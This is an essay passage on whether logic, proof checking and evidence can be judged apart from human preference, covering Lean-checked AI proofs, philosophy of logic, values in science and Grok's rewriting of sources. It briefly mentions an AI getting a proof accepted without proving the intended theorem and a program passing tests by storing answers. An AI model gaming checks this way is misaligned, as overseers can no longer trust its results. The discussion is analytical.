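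This case supports both sides a little. Experts had approved an argument that didn't establish its conclusion, so approval doesn't guarantee validity. But they were right about the theorem and about the classification as a whole, so their approval was still good evidence that the results were true.

People can also withhold approval from work that may be correct. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers at once. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the mathematician Melissa Lee on a senior colleague who tried to read one and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Yuen discusses an OpenAI proof that went beyond his own work. He didn't yet understand the proof, but he presumed it was correct because it reportedly had a Lean version.

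About 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers, none of which had Lean code. This is only weak evidence for Lean, because a single sign error caused all three withdrawals, and with most papers lacking Lean code, one error was more likely than not to appear among them even if Lean made no difference. The better reason to trust the formal proofs is how the checker works.

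### What a checked proof leaves open

A kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement means what they intended. In Lean's standard library, for example, 1 divided by 0 is 0. The convention is harmless and saves trouble elsewhere, but someone who didn't know about it could misread a theorem about division. A worse mistake is to give a theorem assumptions that contradict each other. Contradictory assumptions imply anything, by the principle of explosion, so Lean would accept a proof of the theorem even though nothing could satisfy its assumptions.

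Xena's post recommends tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code, since an AI system may find a way to get a proof accepted without proving what people wanted. A program called Comparator does part of this testing. It confirms that a proof establishes exactly a given statement and uses only the standard axioms. Someone still has to read the statement to check that it matches the intended theorem. Matemáticas y sus fronteras points out that no machine checks whether the Lean version of the invariant subspace theorem matches the paper, and that the two differ in places. For instance, the finite-dimensional transformations approach their limit in a stronger sense in the paper than in the Lean version. Go Check Yourself traced the main statement back to basic definitions and confirmed that it is about Hilbert space, not the more general spaces where people already knew the answer.

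A short statement can have a very long proof, and readers only need to understand the statement and the definitions it uses. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) compares an AI-written proof by Anthropic with the papers it drew on. The final theorem takes up a few lines and states that for positive whole numbers a, b and c, and any whole number n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Many of the intermediate results differed from those in the papers because they covered fewer cases or used other definitions. Asher found no mathematical error in either version. The differences matter to someone who wants to know whether Lean has checked the original papers, but they don't weaken the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

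A checker also can't establish that its axioms are consistent. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent theory can't prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program could list its axioms. A stronger theory may be able to, but the same question then arises about that theory. If Lean's axioms contradicted each other, someone could prove that 0 = 1 and the kernel would accept the proof. Mathematicians have used similar axioms for about a century without finding a contradiction, which is good evidence that they are consistent but, like the evidence for a law of nature, not a proof.

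A checker also doesn't assess whether a theorem matters. It accepts a proof that 1 + 1 = 2 on the same terms as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In OpenAI's work on matrix multiplication, one part of the proof implied a new lower limit on the size of the circuits needed to test whether all the items in a list are different. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, nobody at OpenAI noticed that this solved an old problem until two outside researchers pointed it out. OpenAI's Lean code covered only a special kind of network, so Go Check Yourself wrote and checked the step from there to ordinary circuits. It took people who cared about circuits to recognize that the result mattered.

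### Whether the choice of axioms brings preference back

People chose Lean's axioms partly because the axioms are convenient and lead to mathematics that people enjoy. A sceptic can argue that every checked theorem therefore rests on human preference.

Preferences can influence which definitions mathematicians choose, but not what follows from them. Mathematicians chose the definition of a group because symmetry interested them. Under that definition, the finite simple groups consist of several infinite families and 26 exceptions, known as the sporadic groups. Anyone who would rather have 25 can adopt a different definition, but there are still 26 under the original definition and axioms. Similarly, people invented the rules of chess, but they can't vote on whether a position is checkmate under those rules.

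What a checked proof establishes is that these axioms imply this theorem, and people who dislike the axioms can agree with that. Go Check Yourself ran one kernel on the invariant subspace proof without permission to use the axiom of choice, and the kernel rejected it. A mathematician who doubts that axiom can accept that the standard axioms imply the theorem and still decline to believe the theorem. (Whether the rules of inference are themselves conventions is a further question.)

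So people's preferences do affect formal mathematics, by guiding which axioms they adopt and which problems they set. This is preference in the broadest of the senses that the sceptical argument conflates.

### Programs and experiments

Outside mathematics, computer code comes closest to having a test like proof checking, because a computer can run a program and compare its output with the right answer. But tests cover only some of the possible inputs. A program meant to sort lists could pass 20 tests by storing the 20 answers, and training that rewards passing would reinforce this trick as much as real sorting.

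A formal proof can show that a sorting program works on every possible list, but only if the specification is right. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will satisfy it. It must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Any formal statement may fail to mean what people intended, but the problem is more serious for software, because what people want from a large program is much harder to write down than Fermat's Last Theorem.

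The result of an experiment also doesn't depend on anyone's approval, but an experiment is a weaker test than a proof. Instruments can be wrong, results vary by chance, and each trial may take months. A failed prediction also doesn't show which assumption was wrong, as with the black swan in the trap. Training models on experimental results would make the reward depend on the world, but the reward would be slower and noisier than one from Lean.

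Many questions people ask a language model, such as what caused a war or whether a tax is fair, have no mechanical test. A proof checker could still test a single step of the reasoning once someone had written the premises formally, but it couldn't show whether the premises were true.

A model may also apply what it learns from checkable answers to subjects without a checker. The evidence so far is mixed. Qwen3-14B showed almost no belief bias when it wrote out its reasoning, but the reasoning models that Ozeki and colleagues tested often applied textbook logic where people would use common sense.

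## Whether logic and facts can be judged apart from human values

Lean accepts a proof because every step follows a rule, but people chose the rules. A sceptic can therefore accept that proof checkers apply their rules correctly and still say that the rules themselves depend on human preference. On this view, logic may only describe how people happen to think, or it may be a set of rules they have agreed on.

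### Logic as a habit of thought

Many nineteenth-century philosophers treated logic as part of psychology, a view now called psychologism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychologism* (2007) describes several versions. John Stuart Mill thought that people learn from experience that a statement and its denial can't both be true, chiefly by noticing that belief and disbelief exclude each other in their own minds. Scholars still disagree about whether Mill held this view, because he also wrote that logic concerns things and not our ideas of them. Theodor Lipps argued that logic belongs to psychology because reasoning happens only in minds. Benno Erdmann pointed out that we can't conceive of a different logic, and inferred that logical laws are necessary only for human beings as they have been so far.

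Gottlob Frege replied that this confuses what is true with what people take to be true. A psychological law describes when people accept a conclusion. Following it as advice would only mean continuing to think as people already do, so it can never show that a common habit is mistaken. Belief bias, for example, is a common habit that leads people to accept invalid arguments. If validity were whatever people's habits favour, those arguments would be valid.

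Edmund Husserl added in 1900 that the laws of logic are exact, unlike psychological laws, which are vague and only probable. The laws of logic also aren't about minds. "If every A is a B and every B is a C, then every A is a C" would be about minds only if A, B or C stood for something mental. If the laws of logic described how minds work, nobody could commit a fallacy.

Defenders of psychologism had answers. Gerardus Heymans held that people who seem to commit a fallacy have misunderstood the premises but reason correctly from what they took them to mean. Moritz Schlick said Husserl had simply assumed that all psychological laws are vague. Christoph Sigwart denied that truths exist before someone thinks them. On his view, the planets moved long before Newton as the law of gravity describes, but no true statement about this existed until someone formulated one.

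Heymans's answer probably explains some mistakes, such as reading "if" as "if and only if". It explains belief bias poorly, because in belief bias people judge the same form of argument differently when only the believability of the conclusion changes. Sigwart's point doesn't help the sceptic much either, because even if only thoughts and sentences can be true, whether Newton's were true depended on how the planets moved.

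Richard Kroner instead based logic on a value, namely that every reasoner ought to think what is true. This value may explain why anyone should care about logic, but it doesn't make any particular inference valid. Someone with no interest in truth can still see that "cats are flowers" doesn't follow from "cats need water" and "flowers need water."

### Logic as a convention

In *Truth by Convention*, Quine (1936) gives the best-known objection to the idea that people made logic true by agreeing how to use words such as "if", "not" and "every". He argues that definitions alone can't create logical truths, because a definition only abbreviates. For example, "Everest is more than eight kilometres high" is true because Everest is more than eight thousand metres high and "kilometre" is short for "thousand metres". The definition makes the sentence about kilometres true only because the sentence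 about metres was already true.

A conventionalist therefore has to declare some statements true outright. There are infinitely many logical truths, so nobody can declare them one at a time, and the conventions must be general. Applying a general convention looks like this:

1. Every statement of the form "if p, then p" is true. (This is the convention.)
2. "If it rains, then it rains" has that form.
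3. So "if it rains, then it rains" is true.

The step to line 3 is itself a logical inference. If another convention makes that inference valid, applying that convention requires a further inference, and so on without end. In Quine's words, "logic is needed for inferring logic from the conventions". People also couldn't explain the conventions to one another unless they already understood "if" and "every".

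Quine considered the reply that people might follow the conventions first and state them later, just as they speak before anyone writes a grammar. He conceded that this matches what people do, but doubted that calling logic a convention then adds anything to the observation that people firmly accept it. He also showed that the same method could make parts of science true by convention, such as "nothing is later than itself", so it doesn't distinguish logic from science. Some philosophers still defend unstated conventions.

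Conventions determine what words mean, but changing them does not make a contradiction true. Quine remarks that if a community declared a sentence true both with and without "not", it would only have given "not" a new meaning.

### Achilles and the Tortoise

Quine's regress is a relative of one in Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895). The two characters discuss a step from Euclid:

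- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force it to accept Z by logic.

1. Achilles asks it to accept C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes C in his notebook.
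2. The Tortoise now accepts A, B and C, but still not Z. Achilles protests that Z follows from the three of them. The Tortoise calls this another claim, D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. It accepts D as well.
3. It still hasn't accepted Z, so Achilles writes down E: if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true.
4. Months later the notebook is nearly full. The Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps, with several million to come.

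The Tortoise agrees to every statement Achilles offers and never draws a conclusion. Adding premises doesn't help, because drawing a conclusion requires using a rule of inference, not just agreeing with it. In *Knowledge of Logic*, Boghossian (2001) distinguishes between a disposition to use modus ponens (inferring q from p and "if p, then q") and the belief that this rule never leads from truths to a falsehood.

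Like the Tortoise, a language model that had only stored statements would draw no conclusions from them, even if it had stored every law of logic. A textbook that states modus ponens can't apply it. The ability to draw a conclusion from premises that nobody had combined before therefore can't be another sentence from the training text, although the text may have shaped it. Having a stored answer also doesn't guarantee that a model will apply the rule behind it. The model Jev, for example, gave the textbook answer to the famous conjunction problem but didn't apply the rule to an edited version.

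### Justifying a rule by using it

An obvious justification of modus ponens uses modus ponens itself. It starts from the meaning of "if". If p is true and "if p, then q" is true, then q is true. Both are true here, so q is true. That last step is an application of modus ponens. Boghossian calls such an argument rule-circular. It is less bad than an argument that lists its conclusion among its premises, which could "prove" anything, but a person who doubts the rule will not accept the last step.

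Rule-circular arguments can also support bad rules. The logician Arthur Prior invented a word, "tonk", with two rules: from A, infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B", infer B. Anyone who follows them can go from "snow is white" to "snow is white tonk there are fish on the Moon", and then to "there are fish on the Moon". Someone who already uses tonk could defend its first rule with a short argument that uses tonk.

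Boghossian's remedy is to allow rule-circular arguments only for rules that give a word its meaning. A person who was never disposed to infer q from p and "if p, then q" would not mean *if* by "if", so they couldn't even ask whether the rule is valid. Anyone who does mean *if* by "if" may therefore use the rule before justifying it. On this account, tonk's rules give it no meaning. Boghossian admits that this relies on an unfinished theory of how words get their meanings. In *Meaning and Justification*, Schechter and Enoch agree that people are justified in using modus ponens but argue that facts about meaning can't be the fundamental reason. *Knowledge of Validity* notes that defenders of rule-circular arguments want to assure people who already reason this way that their rules are valid, and don't expect to persuade a sceptic.

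Quine later proposed that observation supports logic in the way it supports the rest of science, so that experience could in principle lead people to revise it. Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, call this shocking and ask how experience could refute "if P, then P". Boghossian's earlier essay gives a reason to doubt Quine's proposal. On Quine's picture, scientists compare packages, each made of a theory and a logic, by how well they predict observations. To choose one, they must reason that the best package is the one that predicts these observations, that this package predicts them, and that it is therefore the best, which already takes some logic. Such comparisons might settle a narrow dispute, such as whether quantum mechanics requires giving up one particular law, but they couldn't test all of logic at once.

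Nobody has justified logic from outside logic. This is as much a problem for the sceptic as for anyone else, since the sceptic also reasons from premises to a conclusion.

### Adjusting rules and inferences to each other

Nelson Goodman argued in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that the justification of reasoning is circular but still legitimate. People justify an inference by showing that it fits the rules they accept, and justify those rules by the inferences they accept. When a rule and an inference conflict, they amend the rule if they can't accept the inference, or reject the inference if they won't amend the rule. John Rawls later called the resulting agreement reflective equilibrium.

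People sometimes revise their judgment of a particular inference and sometimes revise a rule of logic. Many people who accept that roses are flowers because both need water give up the inference when they see that the same reasoning would make mice insects. Classical logic's rule for "if" lets "2 + 2 does not equal 5" imply "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside", and some logicians have found that odd enough to write a different rule.

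The sceptic's case is strongest here, because in Goodman's account people's judgements are part of what justifies a rule. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett objected in 1980 that some people might reflect carefully and still accept the gambler's fallacy, the idea that after a run of heads a coin is due to land tails. Such people would have rules and judgements that fit together, but they would lose money on average if they paid extra to bet on tails. An equilibrium between rules and judgements can therefore be stable and wrong. Still, wanting a rule and a judgement to fit doesn't make them fit, so the process doesn't simply record people's preferences.

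### What rival logics show

Some logics reject rules of classical logic. Paraconsistent logics don't let a contradiction imply everything, and intuitionistic logic doesn't assume "p or not p" for every statement p. People can therefore reason by different rules, and a purpose such as handling unreliable data may be a good reason to choose one system. But once someone has chosen a system, its consequences are fixed, and supporters of different logics can agree about what each one allows.

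For instance, an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. A classical mathematician might prove this by considering √2 raised to the power √2. If the result is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives √2², which is 2, and that is an example. An intuitionist objects that this proof assumes the number is either rational or irrational without finding out which. But √2 raised to the power log₂ 9 is 3, and both √2 and log₂ 9 are provably irrational. Both mathematicians accept this second proof, so they disagree about a step in the first proof and not about the theorem. Some classical theorems have no proof that intuitionists accept, and the two sides still disagree about those.

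### Where a belief came from

Frege granted that people may need experience to learn arithmetic but denied that experience justifies it. A child can learn that 7 + 5 = 12 by counting apples, or from a parent or a song, but none of these is the reason it's true. Ramanujan credited some of his formulas to a goddess. Mathematicians judged them by looking for proofs, and found that most were right and a few were wrong.

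The source of a model's answers doesn't determine whether they are correct. A model may have picked up modus ponens from philosophers, lawyers and detective stories, and the rule is still valid. So the fact that a model learned from what people chose to write doesn't show, as sceptics argue, that it learned only human preferences.

Where a claim came from does matter when there is no other way to judge it. A model can't work out someone's birthday from other facts, so its answer is only as reliable as the text it memorised. But once the proof checker Lean has verified a proof, it makes no difference who suggested it. Most factual claims fall between these two cases.

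### When the evidence is strong enough

In the 1930s and 1940s, philosophers used a similar distinction to keep values out of science. Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that they separated how scientists come up with an idea, which culture and personality might influence, from how they justify it, which should depend only on reason and evidence. In the following decades, several philosophers found that values entered into justification too.

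In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that scientists make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses. The evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of some ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. This argument is harder to set aside than the usual ones, which Rudner dismissed, that scientists choose their topics according to what they value and have human biases. A defender of neutral science can answer that scientists choose their topics before the research begins and that good methods reduce bias.

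Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew the opposite lesson, that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. They should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. A doctor may want to give it to children and a vet may want to give it to pet monkeys, so no single verdict of "accepted" or "rejected" can suit both.

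Say the doctor judges that using a contaminated vaccine would be nine times as bad as withholding a clean one. If p is the probability that the vaccine is clean, the expected costs are

cost of using it = 9 × (1 − p)

cost of withholding it = 1 × p.

Using it is better when 9(1 − p) is less than p, which means when p is above 0.9.

| Probability that it is clean | Expected cost of using it | Expected cost of withholding it | Better choice |
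|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.80 | 0.80 | Withhold |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Either |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.95 | Use |

The doctor's threshold of 0.9 depends only on how bad the two mistakes would be. That judgment doesn't affect the probability p that the vaccine is clean, which comes from the tests. If the vet thinks the two mistakes are equally bad for monkeys, the vet's threshold is 0.5. When p is 0.8, the vet uses the vaccine and the doctor doesn't, although they agree on how likely it is to be clean.

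Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 0.8 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8, and someone must again decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view. He also conceded that physics books state Maxwell's equations as laws, without assigning them a probability.

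Rudner's answer seems to lead to an infinite regress. If nobody could be 80% sure of a thing without first accepting a statement about being 80% sure, nobody could ever be 80% sure of anything. John Norton, a philosopher of science, argues in *Epistemic Virtues* that Rudner's paper doesn't establish the claim in its title. But a published probability is more than a state of mind, because someone has to calculate it by making decisions about data and methods.

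### Values in the data

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) examines decisions scientists make when researching whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer. One decision is how strict a statistical test to use. A stricter test produces fewer false alarms but misses more real harms, so it favours industry over public health. A bigger experiment would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of just 200 rats cost about $3 million.

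Researchers also have to decide how to read the results. In 1978, scientists at Dow Chemical published a study that counted liver tumours in rats, some of which had been given dioxin. Pathologists re-examined the same slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and the three counts differed. In 1990 the seven pathologists couldn't agree about some slides, so they settled them by majority vote. Their figures led Maine to relax its rules. Hiding which rats had received dioxin normally prevents pathologists from seeing what they want to see, but here it could only partly work, because the higher doses caused other liver damage that a pathologist would recognise.

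Then someone has to interpret the counts. At the lowest dose, rats had no significant excess of tumours. The dose may have been safe, or the group of 50 rats may have been too small to show the harm. If the dose gave cancer to an extra 1% of rats, the chance that none of the 50 would be affected is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The data are therefore consistent with the views of both toxicologists who assume that every poison has a safe dose and those who assume that this one doesn't.

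A regulator who receives only a final probability can't see any of these choices, so Douglas concludes that scientists themselves have to consider the consequences of their errors. Douglas also follows Carl Hempel, who held that a value judgement can neither support a hypothesis nor count against it, so scientists still may not believe whatever they like. Elliott (2011) describes the resulting distinction between a direct role, where a value is itself a reason to accept a claim, and an indirect role, where it only affects how much evidence to demand. For example, values play an indirect role when a pathologist counts doubtful lesions as cancer because missing one would be worse, and a direct role when a pathologist miscounts clear cases out of dislike for Dow.

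Scientists can partly meet Jeffrey's ideal by publishing the result under each choice, such as one count with the doubtful lesions and one without. Readers with different values can then see how much the result depends on those values.

A language model that answers yes or no applies a threshold for how probable a claim must be before it says yes, and preference training can move that threshold. If raters penalize wrong answers heavily, a model that used to say yes to a claim it gave an 80% probability may learn to say "I'm not sure" instead. People's values would then have changed its answer without changing the probability it gives the claim.

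### Words that describe and evaluate

Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that some words describe and evaluate at once. A historian who calls a ruler cruel both reports what the ruler did and condemns it. Putnam thought that nobody could say exactly what the descriptive part of such a word covers without relying on the evaluation. For example, "deliberately caused great pain" leaves out the disapproval in "cruel", but it also describes surgeons before anaesthetics, who weren't usually cruel.

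He may be right about "cruel", but historians can report much of what they know without the word. Two historians with different values can agree on how many prisoners a ruler executed and when, while disagreeing about whether the executions were cruel. A model that learns "cruel" from their books will learn the evaluation along with the description, and such words may have no neutral version.

### Testing sources that have interests

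A source with a stake in the answer can still provide evidence, particularly if readers know which way it leans. Suppose a company calls its chemical safe 98% of the time when it is safe and 80% of the time when it isn't. A campaign group leans the other way, and calls the chemical dangerous 98% of the time when it is dangerous and 80% when it isn't. A reader starts out thinking the chemical is equally likely to be safe or dangerous.

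| Who calls the chemical safe | Probability that it is safe |
|---|---|
| The company | 55% |
| The company and another just like it | 60% |
| The campaign group | 91% |
| The company and the campaign group | 92% |

The campaign group's word counts for so much because the statement goes against its interest. It would say "safe" 20% of the time if the chemical were safe and only 2% of the time if it were dangerous. Agreement between opponents is strong evidence for the same reason, while a second company adds little. (The figures assume that each source made up its own mind. If both relied on the same faulty study, their agreement would be worth less.)

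The rat livers are a real example. Dow, the environmental agency and the paper industry had different stakes in the result, and the three readings gave different tumour counts. But in all three, rats on the two higher doses had significantly more tumours than rats that received none, so that finding doesn't depend on whose pathologists one trusts.

Successful prediction is a different kind of test, because the outcome doesn't depend on what anyone wants. In 1705 Edmond Halley predicted that a comet seen in 1682 would return around 1758, and it did, sixteen years after his death. The prediction has to be specific, since "a comet will appear some day" would have come true anyway. Even a specific prediction may still not show which theory is right, as with the models that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law.

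Repeated observation can expose wishful thinking. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot reported a new kind of radiation, N-rays. Several colleagues said they saw it too, but others couldn't. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and secretly removed a prism that the experiment needed, but the French team kept reporting the same readings.

Training on text doesn't automatically apply any of these tests. The model that Li and colleagues studied learned to favour newspapers according to how often other texts agreed with them. This is a weaker test than agreement among opponents, because a hundred texts may all come from people with the same interest. The training texts contain the information a stronger test would need, since people write a great deal about who paid for a study and who later repeated the experiment.

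### Who decides which claim stays

On 20 June 2025 Elon Musk announced a plan for Grok, the model his company xAI develops, to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge". *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok to rewrite* (Ngo, 2025) reports that a forthcoming version would do the rewriting and that xAI would then retrain Grok on the result. The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge* quotes the aim as adding missing information and deleting errors. Musk complained that models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage".

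The complaint has some basis, because even Wikipedia contains tens of millions of facts that conflict with something else in it. But deleting errors requires ranking sources, and under this plan Grok and the people who instruct it would do the ranking. Those instructions can change easily. The Decoder reports that in February 2025 an xAI employee told Grok to ignore sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. The company confirmed the change and said that nobody had authorised it.

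Retraining on the rewritten text would make the ranking hard to notice. If 60% of texts say that the parcel came on Monday and Grok deletes the rest, a model that matches frequencies will raise the probability it gives Monday from about 60% to nearly 100%, without any new evidence about the parcel. The false baking temperature that Slocum and colleagues implanted suggests how firmly a model could hold such a belief. The rewritten corpus would be more consistent, but readers could no longer compare opposing sources in it. Keeping both claims, with a note of who made each and on what evidence, avoids this.

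xAI released an encyclopedia written by Grok, called Grokipedia, in October 2025. Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis compared it with Wikipedia in *What did Elon change?* (2025). Much of it followed Wikipedia closely, but articles about elected officials and controversial subjects differed more than the rest. Grokipedia also cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, including dozens of citations to the conspiracy site Infowars and the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront. Taha Yasseri and Saeedeh Mohammadi found that its articles were longer than Wikipedia's but had fewer references per word, which gives readers less to check.

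Wikipedia's editors are a party to this dispute, so their ratings alone wouldn't settle it. Triedman and Mantzarlis also used ratings by outside scholars, which gave a similar result. Neither comparison measured how many statements in each encyclopedia are false. Both comparisons were possible only because Grokipedia appeared alongside Wikipedia instead of replacing it.

### Moral claims

Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing one healthy visitor and transplanting the organs. Someone who thinks only the number of lives saved matters may say the surgeon should do it, while someone who thinks people have a right not to be killed will say no. Each person's beliefs can be consistent, and the two may agree about every fact in the case.

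Logic and evidence can rule out some moral views. A person who holds that everyone has equal rights and that foreigners have none must revise at least one of those beliefs. Many moral disputes also turn partly on facts, such as whether a punishment deters crime. A statement against the speaker's own interest can also be some evidence. Thomas Jefferson called slavery a moral depravity while owning slaves, so self-interest doesn't explain his opinion. But morality has no test like the predicted return of Halley's comet, at least none that both sides of the transplant case would accept, and several consistent sets of moral beliefs may pass every test.

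Philosophers disagree about whether anything further decides between the sets. Moral realists think one answer about the surgeon is correct whatever anyone feels, and that people can be wrong about it as they can about arithmetic. Expressivists think a moral judgement expresses an attitude or the acceptance of a norm rather than stating a fact. Allan Gibbard has extended this account to judgements about which beliefs are rational. Boghossian objects by describing a man who believes a spaceship behind a comet is coming to fetch him. If the man's basic standards of evidence permit this belief, and no standards are more correct than others, nobody has a basis for insisting that he adopt different ones. An expressivist can reply that the standards we accept apply to him whether or not he accepts them. Boghossian asks what entitles us to hold such standards if nothing makes them more correct than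 his. The same dispute could arise over someone who sees nothing wrong with cruelty.

Disagreement alone doesn't refute the realist, because logicians disagree too. But a classical mathematician and an intuitionist share enough rules to check most of each other's proofs. The two people arguing about the surgeon can check each other's reasoning completely, find no mistake, and still disagree. A realist may answer that these two people also share starting points, such as the belief that pointless suffering is bad, and that people have barely begun to work out what those imply.

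Until someone settles this, a developer who trains a model to give one answer about the surgeon is choosing between sets of values that logic and observation don't rule out. Training the model to explain which principles lead to which answer avoids that choice, but it also reflects a judgement about what a model should do.
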